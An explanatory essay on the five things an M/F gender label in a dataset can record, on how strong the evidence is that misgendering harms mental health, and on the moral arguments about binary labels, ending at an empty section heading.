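# Misgendering and binary gender labels in research datasets

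## What a gender label in a dataset can refer to

Many research datasets about people have a column headed "sex" or "gender" in which every row holds an M or an F. This is called a binary label because it allows only two values. Hospitals, survey firms and computer scientists all produce such columns, often without noting what the letter records. It might be the entry on a birth record, the current state of the person's body, the marker on their passport, their own sense of their gender, or someone else's impression of it. For most people all five give the same letter, so the ambiguity goes unnoticed. When they differ, an M can be right in one sense and wrong in another. The label may also misgender the person, which means referring to or classifying them by a gender other than the one they identify with.

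The ambiguity in a label often comes from the question used to collect it. According to the National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a consensus report by a panel of US experts, most surveys and forms use a single item for both sex and gender. Some of these items ask for sex, some ask for gender, and some do not specify. HL7, an organisation that writes technical standards for exchanging medical records, describes a similar problem with health records in its guide to sex and gender data. The US office that coordinates health data standards had a data element named "Sex (Assigned at Birth)", but people also used it to record other things, such as the sex relevant to a lab test. The office shortened the name to "Sex".

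### The five meanings

Sex is classification as male or female by reproductive biology; scholars and governments disagree about which traits define it and whether it has exceptions. A dataset often holds only sex recorded at birth, which is the entry on a person's birth record. In Western countries, a medical professional typically decides that entry by looking at the newborn's external genitalia, according to the National Academies. Some writers call it sex "assigned at birth" and others sex "observed at birth". Both phrases imply a position in a dispute, which "recorded" avoids.

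A gender label can refer to a person's present bodily traits, such as organs, hormone levels, blood values and chromosomes. Only some of these stay the same for life. *Formatting the two-step gender measure* (Holtzman and Saperstein, 2026) describes the sex recorded at birth as a "single, distant proxy" for the relevant biology, one that by definition cannot show change. A label can also be a poor guide to the bodies of people who are not trans. HL7 gives the example of a patient with polycystic ovary syndrome, whose hormone levels a laboratory might reject as invalid unless the order mentions the condition.

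The marker on a legal document is the letter currently on a person's passport, driving licence, identity card or birth certificate. One person's documents can have different markers because each authority has its own rules and changes them from time to time.

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, or something else. HL7 accepts only the person's own report as a source for it, and suggests "unknown" for an infant or a patient who cannot communicate.

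Perceived gender is the gender that an observer attributes to someone from appearance, voice, name or behaviour. Different cues can lead an observer to attribute different genders to the same person. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a woman named Alex. A stranger might think she is a man after reading her name, but a woman after seeing her.

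A transgender (or trans) person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth, and a cisgender person has one that matches it. A trans man, for example, was recorded as female at birth and identifies as a man. A nonbinary person identifies as neither solely a man nor solely a woman. Nonbinary people generally fit the definition of transgender, although the National Academies panel cautions that not everyone who fits it uses the word for themselves. Because being trans depends on both gender identity and the sex recorded at birth, a dataset with a single M/F column cannot show who in it is trans, whichever of the five facts the column records.

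### One trans man under each meaning

A trans man in England has an F on his birth record. He has taken testosterone for several years and changed the marker on his passport, and people who hear him on the phone assume he is a man. Five data collectors who each mean something different by "gender" would fill in his row as follows.

| Meaning of the field | His value | Where the value comes from |
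|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | F | The original entry on his birth record |
| Present bodily traits | No single letter | Male-typical on some tests, female-typical or neither on others |
| Marker on a legal document | M on the passport, possibly F on the birth certificate | The rules of each issuing authority |
| Gender identity | M | His own answer |
| Perceived gender | M on the phone | The impression of whoever is listening |

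A single M or F describes a trans man's body poorly once he takes testosterone, because the hormone changes some traits and leaves others alone. In the cohort behind *Course of Testosterone Levels and Potential Biochemical Biomarkers of Androgenization*, trans men's average haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) rose from 39.4 to 43.8 percent over twelve months of treatment. *Gender Reassignment and the Role of the Laboratory* (Ramasamy, 2024) reviews studies of this kind, which suggest using the male reference range for red-cell measures once a trans man is on stable treatment. His testosterone will also look like that of cisgender men, but his oestradiol and several other reproductive hormones may match the typical pattern of neither sex. Kidney function is usually estimated from creatinine, a waste product that varies with muscle mass, using a formula that differs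 by sex. Since testosterone can add muscle, it is unclear which formula fits him, and Ramasamy mentions a more direct measurement as one alternative.

The sex marker on his passport depends on where he lives and when he applied. The UK government's guidance, *Change your name or personal details on your passport*, lists three kinds of acceptable evidence: a Gender Recognition Certificate, a new birth or adoption certificate, or a doctor's letter confirming that the change is likely to be permanent. If he used the letter, he may well have an M on his passport and an F on his birth certificate. New US passports show only sex at birth, under the policy in the State Department's *Sex Markers in Passports*, which follows an executive order of January 2025. Older ones stay valid until they expire, the holder replaces them, or the department invalidates them. The marker of an American in his position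 could therefore change from M back to F at his next renewal, even if nothing about him had changed. The American Civil Liberties Union is challenging the policy in court. According to the ACLU's *Orr v. Trump*, last updated in September 2026, the exchange of evidence will run until at least spring 2027.

The M recorded over the phone is the least stable entry. It is plausible, since *Testosterone therapy masculinizes speech and gender presentation in transgender men* found that trans men on testosterone spoke at a much lower pitch than cisgender women. But results vary between men, and *Toward a Protocol for Transmasculine Voice* cites clinical work in which trans men who had started testosterone were still frequently misgendered by voice. A different caller, or the same caller looking at an old photograph, might record F.

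He would almost certainly call an F under the heading "gender" misgendering, and the same goes for an F in an unlabelled column that other people read as his gender. People who think such a column should record sex would reply that the F is correct and that an M would be the error. An F under "sex recorded at birth" is harder to classify. It falls outside the definition of misgendering given above because it describes his birth record, not his identity, but he may still find the question intrusive or suspect that whoever reads the answer will treat it as the truth about him.

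A clinician might need some information that a trans man would rather not see in a dataset's gender column, but seldom needs the letter itself. For example, NHS guidance from August 2026 recommends that trans men aged 25 to 64 consider cervical screening if they still have a cervix. A trans man gets invitations automatically if his family doctor's practice has him on file as F, but must opt in if it has him as M. Whether screening is relevant depends on whether he has a cervix, which neither letter establishes, since he may have had a hysterectomy. HL7 says that the ideal information for many clinical decisions is a list of the organs a patient has. It adds that such lists are often missing because patients decline to give the details or busy staff do not ask, so clinicians use a rougher category instead.

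A record can hold all of this in separate fields. HL7 Australia's *AU Base Implementation Guide* includes a sample record for an invented trans woman, Patricia Roth. Her birth certificate lists her as male, her passport lists her as female, and she identifies as female. The record specifies male-typical settings for radiology and female-typical laboratory ranges for blood fats, liver function and thyroid tests. Yet the summary line at the top lists her only as "Male". A researcher who exported only that line would get a binary column without any of the other information.

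### Four ways a label gets into a dataset

How a label was produced limits what it can mean. The most direct way to produce one is to ask the person, who is the only authority on their own gender identity and can usually also report the sex on their birth record and the marker on their passport. They know less about how they come across to others. Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, reviewed 45 studies of the voices of trans and other gender-diverse speakers, and in some of those studies the speakers' ratings of their own voices differed from listeners' ratings. The question also has to be clear. Someone who sees only "Sex: M/F" has to guess which fact the researcher wants, and the trans man in the example could truthfully tick either box. Many survey researchers therefore use a two-step question, which asks separately for sex recorded at birth and current gender identity.

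A label copied from a record shows what a document said on a certain date, under its issuer's rules. HL7's format for copied entries includes the type of document, the issuer, the name of the original field and the date of acquisition, so that a later reader can find out, for instance, what an X on a particular driving licence meant. A table that keeps only the letter loses this information. Copies can also be wrong. HL7 warns that the value medical systems hold as sex at birth may not match the birth certificate because of how staff collect it. A copied letter can also change meaning between systems. One hospital may fill in a general "gender" field for administrative or social purposes, and another may then use it to choose the normal range for a blood test.

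Some gender labels record an observer's judgement, as when an interviewer codes a caller from the sound of their voice or an annotator labels photographs of strangers. These observers know only what they perceived and have no access to the person's identity. Rosi and McGettigan found that pitch is the strongest cue in voices, but the listener may matter as well. In some of the studies, trans and nonbinary listeners judged voices differently from cisgender listeners, while in others the two groups gave similar ratings. The medical professional who fills in a birth record is also an observer, but has physical evidence that the annotator lacks. Observers' labels therefore vary greatly in quality, depending on what evidence the observer had.

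Finally, a gender label can come from software. Automatic gender recognition assigns a gender to a person from a face, voice or other data. The software typically learns from examples that are already labeled, so its output reflects whatever those labels recorded. Dong and Wang describe what happens when developers merge two lists of first names, one tied to sex recorded at birth and the other to self-reported gender. The resulting guesses conflate the two and measure neither properly. In their view, no software can predict gender identity, although it may estimate how people perceive someone in a given setting. A guess will still match identity for most people, because trans people are a small minority, but that doesn't make it reliable for a person whose looks or name suggest a gender other than their own. Using predicted values only to fill gaps in the data and describe a group, without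 acting on any individual, is called gender imputation.

### Misgendering in speech, on forms, in records and by classifiers

Misgendering in speech happens at a particular moment. When a receptionist calls a trans man "madam", perhaps by accident, he can correct her immediately. She may be going by his appearance or by an "F" on her screen.

On a form, by contrast, people classify themselves, but only among choices the designer has fixed beforehand. If the item reads "Gender: M/F", the trans man can truthfully tick M. A nonbinary respondent has no true answer and must either pick a wrong one or leave the item blank. The same binary label can therefore misgender one trans person and not another.

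A stored record lasts, and it reaches people who have never met the person it describes. It may misgender someone even though nobody made a mistake. If a clinic wrote F under "gender" for a trans man before he came out, the entry matched what the clinic knew at the time and became misgendering later because nobody updated it. He may never see the entry, or he may discover it years later when a letter arrives with the wrong title.

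A classifier applies one rule to everybody whose data it processes, often without their knowledge. Dong and Wang add that people can contest and shift one another's expectations in conversation, whereas a model stays the same until its developer decides to change it. They also object to correct predictions, which they say bypass a person's authority over their own gender. Strictly speaking, that is a separate complaint, since a correct guess misgenders nobody. A column headed "perceived gender" is a harder case. An F there for the trans man may accurately report what an annotator thought, and it doesn't contradict anything he has said about himself. Dong and Wang nevertheless hold that telling someone they do not look like their gender is generally an insult, however carefully the heading limits the claim.

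## How strong the evidence of harm from misgendering is

Many trans and nonbinary people say that misgendering upsets them, and there is little reason to doubt them. Whether it also damages their mental health is less certain. Most studies find a correlation, but it is often small, it involves different symptoms in different studies, and few researchers collected data that could separate cause from effect. Nearly all of this work is about misgendering by other people, and very little concerns labels in records or datasets, so judging how a wrong M or F affects the person it describes requires extrapolation.

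### How common it is and how people react

Trans PULSE Canada surveyed 2,873 trans and nonbinary people aged 14 and over in 2019. *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada* (Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 1,091 nonbinary participants who said how often people used the wrong name, pronoun or gendered language for them. Fifty-nine percent said it happened daily, 30 percent weekly or monthly, and 11 percent yearly or less. Among participants who identified as men or women, 25 percent said it happened daily. The difference is probably because strangers assume that everyone is a man or a woman unless told otherwise. About 40 percent of nonbinary participants who had received all the medical treatment they wanted still reported daily misgendering.

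When asked how being misgendered felt, 58 percent of respondents said it was very or quite upsetting, 25 percent were neutral, and 17 percent said it was not that upsetting or not upsetting at all. Only 13 percent corrected people most or all of the time. Any average effect on mental health will therefore combine the majority who found misgendering distressing with the large minority who did not.

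A smaller British study suggests a lower frequency. For *Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions experienced in the day-to-day lives*, Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues (2024) asked 39 trans and nonbinary adults, most of them nonbinary students, to fill in a checklist of microaggressions (brief everyday slights, intended or not) every evening for ten days. Participants reported wrong pronouns on 34 percent of days, and 72 percent of them reported it at least once. The two samples differ, so the gap may mean little. It may also be that people who tick "daily" on a questionnaire mean something closer to "all the time", and that an evening checklist gives a more literal count.

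Outright denial of someone's gender seems to be much rarer than use of the wrong word. In the same diaries, participants reported such denial on only 4 percent of days. In *Invalidation and Mental Health Among Nonbinary Individuals*, Johnson, LeBlanc and colleagues (2024) studied "invalidation", the refusal to accept a person's gender identity as real, among 302 trans and nonbinary adults from New York, San Francisco and Atlanta. Average levels were low, although a minority had high scores. Nonbinary participants reported more invalidation than trans men and women, and people who reported more of it had worse mental health.

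### Correlations with mental health

Jacobsen and colleagues compared people misgendered daily with those misgendered less often on three standard questionnaires. They made the comparison before and after adjusting for age, income, race, disability, sex recorded at birth, medical treatment, how often others could tell that the person was trans, social support, and a sense of belonging among nonbinary people. The table shows differences in average score relative to the daily group. An asterisk marks a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

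| Outcome | Weekly or monthly, unadjusted | Weekly or monthly, adjusted | Yearly or less, unadjusted | Yearly or less, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 20) | −0.795* | −0.555* | −1.661* | −0.725 |
| Depression (0 to 30) | −0.450 | 0.015 | −2.379* | −0.424 |
| Wellbeing (five-point scale) | 0.085 | 0.016 | 0.180* | 0.029 |

Only one of the six adjusted differences is statistically significant. People misgendered weekly or monthly scored about half a point lower on anxiety than people misgendered daily, a difference of roughly a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.048 to 1.062 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. These figures come from the journal's corrected version of the article.

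People misgendered yearly or less had an even larger adjusted difference in anxiety, 0.725 points, but there were only 118 of them and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. This is weak evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show that there was none. For depression, the unadjusted gap of 2.4 points shrank by more than four fifths after adjustment, so most of it reflected other differences between the groups.

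Jacobsen and colleagues call the result surprising, given how upsetting their participants found misgendering. One of their explanations is that the distress may be intense but short-lived. Another is that depression scores were high across the whole sample, averaging 15.2 against a common screening threshold of 10, which left limited variation for misgendering to explain. They doubt that misgendering is unrelated to depression. They may be right, but their survey cannot distinguish these explanations from the simpler one that the effect on depression is very small.

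An earlier study by McLemore, which Jacobsen and colleagues discuss, found nearly the reverse. Among mostly binary trans people, more frequent misgendering was associated with more depression and stress but not more anxiety. McLemore did not adjust for confounders (other factors that could produce the correlation), and the two studies sampled different populations, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, if misgendering strongly affected one particular kind of symptom, the studies should agree better on which one.

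The most alarming figures come from *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (2025), by the Trevor Project, a US organisation that runs crisis services for LGBTQ+ young people. It used answers from 12,174 trans and nonbinary people aged 13 to 24, who said how many people in their lives used the pronouns they wanted. Among those who answered "a lot" or "most/all", 11 percent had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17 percent of those who answered "none", "a few" or "some".

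The brief also reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.78. Odds are the number of people with an outcome divided by the number without it, so the group with more pronoun respect had 31 percent lower odds of an attempt. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.60, so adjustment removed some of the gap, even though the analysts controlled only for age, sexual orientation, gender identity, and race or ethnicity. They did not control for family support, bullying, violence, household income or earlier mental illness, any of which could plausibly matter more than the four factors they included.

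A fourth study, *Associations between misgendering, invalidation, pride, community connectedness, and trauma among nonbinary adults* (Colson, Matsuno and colleagues, 2024), found that both misgendering and invalidation correlated with post-traumatic stress among 610 nonbinary adults in the United States and Canada. The thesis behind the article, *Trauma, Misgendering, Invalidation, Pride, and Community Connectedness among Nonbinary Adults* (Colson, 2023), shows that the link was stronger for invalidation. Misgendering alone accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in post-traumatic symptoms. When added to a model that already included invalidation, it explained a further 0.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Invalidation explained a further 12 percent when added after misgendering.

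This is probably the most informative null result in the literature. People who report one experience tend to report the other, so the model may attribute some of the effect of misgendering to invalidation. But the diary study found a similar pattern. When Doyle and colleagues included all types of slight in the same model, participants who reported more wrong pronouns over the ten days did not have clearly worse average scores on any measure, whereas those who reported more denial of their gender had more depressive symptoms. The study had only 39 participants, so this support is weak. Colson suggests that a wrong pronoun can be a stranger's mistake, while accusing someone of faking their identity is a direct attack.

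In correlating misgendering with trauma symptoms, Colson controlled for age and for how people joined the study, but not for violence or other trauma. The symptom checklist refers to "the stressful experience" without tying it to gender, so participants could have had any event in mind. Colson also cites a large US survey in which 55 percent of nonbinary respondents had experienced sexual assault. If people who face more hostility of every kind are also misgendered more, we would expect misgendering to correlate with trauma symptoms even if it caused none of them.

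### Why these correlations do not establish cause

The Trevor Project recruited participants through advertisements on social media, and the Canadian team through online outreach, Pride festivals and community contacts. No one knows how people who ignored the invitations would have answered. This makes the percentages hard to generalise and can distort the correlation between misgendering and distress in either direction. The correlation will look weaker than it is if the surveys miss people who are rarely misgendered and feel fine, and stronger if they miss people who are often misgendered but untroubled by it.

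Distress may also affect how much misgendering people report. Someone who is depressed or anxious may recall more incidents than someone who had the same week in a better mood, and may be quicker to count an ambiguous remark. Jacobsen and colleagues asked how often misgendering happened "in general", and answers to such a broad question depend heavily on memory and judgment. The correlation could therefore appear even if misgendering had no effect on distress.

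Family support is the most obvious confounder. Parents who call their trans son "he" may also drive him to appointments and take his side against the school, while parents who call him "she" may also have threatened to throw him out. If boys whose parents call them "she" are more likely to attempt suicide, the pronoun may be part of the reason, but so may the other ways their parents treat them. The Trevor Project's question makes the problem worse, because the number of people who respect a boy's pronouns is nearly the same as the number of supportive people in his life.

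People building a dataset need to know the effect of a pronoun or gender label by itself, because a correct label in a column comes with no other support. A survey that cannot separate this effect from the effect of support in general cannot be used to measure it. The distinction may matter less to a parent, since using the right pronoun is arguably part of supporting a child.

Surveys often ask about misgendering and mental health over different periods. The Trevor Project asked young people whether others currently respected their pronouns, but asked about suicide attempts over the previous year, so some attempts may have happened before that treatment began. A family might have started using a child's pronouns because of an attempt, which would hide a real benefit, or a young person might have come out only after an attempt. The Canadian survey asked about mental health over the past one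 or two weeks but set no definite period for misgendering.

Adjusting for confounders can also remove part of the effect a study is trying to measure. This would happen if misgendering drives people away from friends, losing friends makes them depressed, and the study controls for social support. Jacobsen and colleagues did control for it, so their adjusted figures could be too low. But in their sample, average support hardly differed between people misgendered daily and those misgendered yearly or less (3.45 against 3.56 on a five-point scale). Controlling for support therefore probably does not explain much of why the depression gap shrank.

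### What repeated measurement adds

Surveying the same people more than once addresses some of these problems. *Understanding the Impact of Gender Identity Nonaffirmation* (Lloyd, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 454 trans and gender-nonconforming people in England twice, 12 months apart. Nonaffirmation means that others fail to recognise a person's gender identity, which includes misgendering but is broader. The researchers proposed that nonaffirmation causes distress by frustrating the basic psychological needs for competence (feeling capable), relatedness (feeling close to others) and autonomy (feeling in charge of one's own life).

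Their model accounts for each person's earlier scores, so a participant who was already depressed in the first survey does not count as evidence that nonaffirmation caused the depression. This is an improvement on a single survey. The indirect effects were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.03 and 0.05 for distress. A coefficient of 0.05 means that a person one standard deviation higher on nonaffirmation would score a twentieth of a standard deviation higher on depression by that path. Nonaffirmation had an indirect effect on depression, stress and life satisfaction through frustrated competence, but it had no clear indirect effect through any of the three needs on anxiety, the one outcome that survived adjustment in Canada. Two results only just passed the usual 5 percent threshold (p = 0.049).

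The order of events is also less certain than the year between surveys suggests, because the link Lloyd and colleagues report between nonaffirmation and frustrated needs is based on answers from the same second survey. Someone who felt incapable and isolated that month might well have noticed more slights. The researchers acknowledge that other causal arrangements are possible, and that frustrated needs and distress may reinforce each other. A change between the surveys, such as a break with parents, could also have worsened both.

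Diaries shorten the gap to a day. They also let researchers compare each person with themselves, and so answer a criticism that researchers cannot answer with ordinary surveys. As Doyle and colleagues recount, the psychologists Scott Lilienfeld and Jonathan Haidt have both criticised research on microaggressions. The critics argue that the concept is poorly validated and the evidence weak, and that traits such as neuroticism could explain why people who report more slights feel worse. But a person's neuroticism stays roughly the same from one day to the next, so it cannot be the reason if they feel worse on days when people misgender them than on other days.

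In the 351 diary entries, people who reported more microaggressions overall had more gender dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between one's gender and one's body or how others see one), more depressive and anxious symptoms, and lower self-esteem. But none of these four outcomes was clearly worse on days when a person reported more microaggressions than usual, or on the day after. Lilienfeld's explanation predicts this pattern. The pattern also fits the researchers' own view that single slights do little and the damage builds up over months and years, too slowly for ten days of diaries to detect.

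Doyle and colleagues also analyzed each type of slight separately. On days when participants ticked more kinds of wrong-pronoun incident, they reported more dysphoria, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each additional kind. Depressive symptoms, anxiety and self-esteem showed no clear change. The researchers rightly describe this analysis as exploratory, because it involved twenty within-person comparisons. Two passed the 5 percent threshold, and one would be expected to do so by chance. The pronoun result was the stronger of the two and matches what trans people say in interviews, so it deserves some weight. The researchers' conclusion that the study "further confirm[s]" the harm of microaggressions is harder to defend.

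A larger diary study did find effects within individuals. According to Doyle and colleagues, Puckett and colleagues followed 167 trans and gender-diverse people for 56 days and found worse mental health on days when participants experienced marginalisation and on the following day. Marginalisation included more serious treatment than a wrong pronoun, but nonaffirmation, measured separately, predicted a drop in positive mood. The study still cannot establish the direction of cause within a single day. If participants fill in one form in the evening, they report the day's events and mood together, and a bad mood can affect how they remember the morning.

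Together, the studies make it quite likely that misgendering causes distress at the time, particularly about gender. A lasting effect on anxiety or depression is plausible, but its size is unknown and the better-controlled estimates are small. The figures on suicide attempts are a reason to take the young people concerned seriously, but they are a poor basis for estimating the effect of changing a pronoun, let alone a data field.

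### From spoken words to recorded labels

A wrong gender label in a dataset probably affects people differently from misgendering in conversation. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that the impact may depend on whether the misgendering comes from a relative, an employer or a stranger, and on whether it is repeated or deliberate. A dataset label is usually assigned by someone with no personal relationship to the person, and the error is often unintentional, but it lasts longer than a spoken word and is harder to correct.

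Direct research on misgendering by machines is mostly about attitudes. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people, three of them technology designers. The interviewees had overwhelmingly negative views of automatic gender recognition. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and worried about privacy and being misgendered. For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), Dev and colleagues surveyed nonbinary people about software that processes English and documented concerns about misgendering and erasure. Both studies are partly dated because they came before chat assistants were in wide use. They recorded people's objections and fears but did not measure changes in health.

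When judging a particular dataset, it helps to ask how the label could affect the person. They might see it, someone might treat them according to it, or it might leave them out of the findings. The evidence is different in each case.

#### Seeing the label

Finding the wrong letter under "gender" in one's medical file is fairly similar to hearing the wrong pronoun. The diary result on dysphoria is probably the best available guide to the effect: some distress that day for many people, and none for others. How much depends partly on what they take the letter to mean. Colson's results hint that wrong words do most of their harm when they signal that a person's gender isn't real. If so, an outdated entry that a clerk readily fixes should hurt less than the same entry after a refusal to change it, but none of these studies tested that.

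The people recorded in many research datasets never see their own rows. Participants in an anonymised survey may see the question but not the cleaned file, and people whose photographs end up in a collection may not know that it exists. The stored label is therefore unlikely to distress them directly, though some people find out about it later. Survey figures on daily misgendering are also weak evidence of harm from such a dataset, because a person does not experience another incident each time an analyst loads the file.

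#### Being treated according to the label

A label can affect someone who never sees it if it determines how others address them, which services they get or whether an official believes their documents. There is some evidence about the effects of gender markers on identity documents. Restar, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Legal gender marker and name change*, surveyed 600 trans adults in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. They excluded 97 who did not want to change their marker, then compared 66 people who had changed it on both their passport and their driving licence or state ID, 165 who had changed it on one, and 272 who had changed it on neither.

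People who had changed both documents had about a third the odds of clinically significant anxiety (odds ratio 0.37) and of high overall psychiatric distress (0.33) compared with people who had changed neither. They also had about half the odds of having felt upset in the past month by how others treated them because of their gender. The difference in depression was too uncertain to support a conclusion. People who had changed only one document were less often upset by mistreatment than those who had changed neither, but their mental health was not clearly different.

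These effects are much larger than those in the studies of spoken misgendering, but there are good reasons to distrust their size. Among people who had changed their gender marker on both documents, only one had significant anxiety and two had high overall distress, so a few different answers would have altered the ratios considerably. Everyone in that group had received some medical treatment to affirm their gender, and 94 percent had changed their name on both documents, compared with 54 percent and 2 percent of those who had changed their gender marker on neither. Restar and colleagues adjusted for income, age, education and several other factors, but not for medical treatment or a changed name, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of changing the gender marker, and they say it does not establish cause.

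Other work on identity documents fits the idea that treatment matters more than the letter on the document. *Health, disability and quality of life among trans people in Sweden*, a web-based survey, found that lack of legal gender recognition predicted worse self-rated health and lower quality of life, but so did bad experiences with health care. Clowater's *I have to do so much more work* studied nonbinary people in Ontario, Canada, who had obtained an X on their documents. Institutions still handled them as men or women, and they had to push for changes themselves. The X had limited value when institutions' systems were designed for an M or an F.

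A label can cause people to be treated in harmful ways without misgendering them. Trans men recorded as M, for example, miss out on invitations to cervical screening. So a dataset builder who asks only whether a label respects people's identity will miss some of the harm it can do, and will also miss cases where an F would do nothing but offend.

#### Being left out of the findings

A binary label can also harm people by hiding their situation, including how often they are misgendered. When Jacobsen and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misgendering and similar experiences, they found that nonbinary people made up anywhere from none to three quarters of the participants. Only one of those studies reported separate results for them, and its sample was small. The finding that 59 percent of nonbinary people reported daily misgendering, against 25 percent of trans men and women, depends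 on having recorded who was nonbinary. An M/F column would have merged the two groups into a single figure and concealed the difference.

If a column cannot distinguish a group, no analysis of that column can show how the group is doing. This kind of harm does not depend on anybody's feelings, so the weaknesses of the psychological studies do not affect the evidence for it. How much people lose as a result is still uncertain. *Institutional Violence Perpetrated against Transgender Individuals in Health Services*, a review of qualitative research, includes interviews that Burchell and colleagues held with 12 nonbinary people in and around Waterloo, Ontario. The barriers to health care they found included "informational erasure", roughly the absence of nonbinary people from what health workers know, and "institutional erasure", their absence from forms and policies. Twelve interviews can show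 that such barriers exist, but not how many people face them or how far better data would remove them.

Adding a gender category helps only if analysts can use it. Johnson and colleagues required each participant to choose a single category, and believe they undercounted nonbinary people because some would have ticked both "nonbinary" and "man" or "woman". The Canadian team offered a separate option for Indigenous and other cultural gender identities, such as two-spirit. They left the people who chose it out of the comparison between binary and nonbinary participants because they did not think Western categories fitted those people. The comparison therefore does not show how often people in this group were misgendered.

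## Moral arguments for and against binary labels

Nobody knows how much psychological harm misgendering does, and a label that people never see may do almost none. But several objections to binary labels would hold even if nobody felt hurt. They concern whether the label is true, who has the right to choose it, and how the categories affect the people sorted into them. All of them apply to an M/F field for gender identity, but fewer apply to an M/F field for sex.

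### A field with no true answer

The simplest argument requires no theory of what gender is.

1. A field headed "gender identity" should offer a true value for everyone it covers.
2. Some people identify as neither solely a man nor solely a woman.
3. A field that allows only "man" and "woman" has no true value for them.
4. So a gender identity field should allow more than two values.

Dembroff and Wodak (2018), in *He/She/They/Ze*, argue that believing everybody is really a man or a woman is no reason to reject the second premise, because that belief, even if true, is about gender and not about what people identify as. Telling a nonbinary person that they don't identify as nonbinary is like telling a Muslim that they identify as a Christian. Byrne (2023), in *Pronoun Problems*, rejects most of their paper but not this premise. He suspects that being nonbinary amounts to being feminine in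 some respects and masculine in others, which would include many people who never call themselves nonbinary. But he accepts that the rapper Angel Haze, the main example in both papers, is nonbinary.

A better objection is that all datasets simplify. Age in whole years is slightly wrong for nearly everyone, and people accept this. But 37 is close to the truth for someone aged 37 and a half, whereas neither "man" nor "woman" is close for Haze, who identifies as having no gender. A binary label is partly right for some other people, such as Paige Abendroth, whom Dembroff and Wodak describe. Her identity switches between man and woman several times a day, and she prefers "she" because she spends about 80 percent of her time in "female mode".

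A few false values will hardly change an average over a large sample, so an analyst who only wants the average might tolerate them. But leaving those entries blank would usually work just as well, without recording anything false.

The argument applies only to fields presented as recording identity, not to a two-value field for sex recorded at birth or perceived gender.

### Who has the last word

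Bettcher (2009), in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, argued that trans politics should start from the principle that trans people have authority over their own gender. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, explains the reasoning. In the trans communities Bettcher describes, saying "I am a woman" is more like calling oneself a philosopher than reporting that one meets certain criteria. The speaker takes on a commitment that makes sense of their reasons for acting. Respecting people as autonomous means leaving such commitments to them rather than overruling what they say, so a record of someone's gender should contain their own answer.

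On this view, a menu with only two gender options is objectionable even if nobody selects the wrong one, because the designer has excluded some answers in advance.

One worry is that people can be mistaken or insincere about their gender. Some opponents of trans rights say they identify as attack helicopters, hoping to force others either to accept an absurdity or to stop taking anyone's word. After a gunman killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado Springs in 2022, defence lawyers said that their client was nonbinary. Woollard responds that people's authority over their own gender is real but not absolute. A claim to a gender can fail, but outsiders almost never have the private information needed to know this, and prying for it would usually be wrong. *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* argues that an unqualified duty never to reject a claim is implausibly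 strong, and proposes a weaker authority that gives people a right to recognition when they can defend their claim against challenges.

The difference between these positions matters little in a survey, because researchers cannot cross-examine respondents and should not do so anyway. Either position would let researchers discard the response "attack helicopter" without doubting everyone else's answers.

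It is harder to explain why someone who uses "woman" in a different sense should accept the principle. Woollard acknowledges that denying a trans woman's claim may be correct by the rules of the dominant practice, which ties gender to genitals. Bettcher replies that this practice is abusive because it makes people signal their genitals through dress and behaviour and punishes those who do not comply. That may be right, but it is a further moral claim, and a researcher who rejects it can consistently reject the principle too.

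The argument that people have authority over their own gender labels is strongest when a dataset field is explicitly about identity, since nobody else is better placed to answer. It doesn't give them comparable authority over the contents of their birth record or the results of a blood test.

### Putting someone in a social position

Kukla and Lance (2022), in *Telling Gender*, focus on what gender words do. They imagine a village with no custom of adoption, where a family takes in an orphaned baby. Years later a neighbour tells the child that these are not her real parents, and she insists that they are. The two agree on every fact about her birth. What she wants is for the village to treat her as this couple's child. Kukla and Lance think that calling someone a man is similar, and closer to calling him a friend than to calling him tall. It subjects him to expectations about his clothes,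 voice, work and much else. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Calling people men or women helps to hold them to the norms for men or women.
2. People should control their own social position as long as this does not hurt others.
3. Gendering people against their word takes that control away.
4. So it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

The philosopher Stephanie Kapusta defines misgendering broadly, in a way that fits this account. As Byrne quotes her, the definition includes "gender terms that exclude transgender women from the category woman" as well as male pronouns. By that standard, a questionnaire that lists "woman" and "trans woman" as alternatives could misgender a respondent even though it offers more than two options.

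The second premise includes a limit. Kukla and Lance point out that nobody has to accept a person's declaration "I am your sovereign!", however much it matters to that person, because accepting it would unjustly restrict everyone else. People who want to keep trans women out of women's prisons or women's sport believe some gender claims also burden others, and the premise does not settle whether they are right.

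Another objection is that gender words sometimes only describe. A clinic's form may use "woman" to find out who needs a cervical smear. Kukla and Lance accept that this happens but think clinics should stop, because the word misgenders some patients and is imprecise. They would have clinics ask about the cervix instead. That advice works less well if a study is about sex itself, because then no narrower trait can replace it. Labeling the field "sex recorded at birth" would at least make clear exactly which fact it holds.

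By Kukla and Lance's own account, gender norms bind people through repeated public recognition. The argument therefore applies to an F in a hospital system that prints letters and allocates beds, but not to an F in one row of an anonymised research file, which doesn't contribute to that recognition.

Kukla and Lance hold that a speech act misfires when the speaker lacks the proper authority. For example, someone who runs through a maternity ward shouting names has not named any babies. If strangers have no authority over a trans man's gender, it is unclear why their calling him "she" doesn't misfire too. It may work because other people go along with it. If so, many research labels can't do this kind of harm, because they have no audience.

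### From pronouns to data fields

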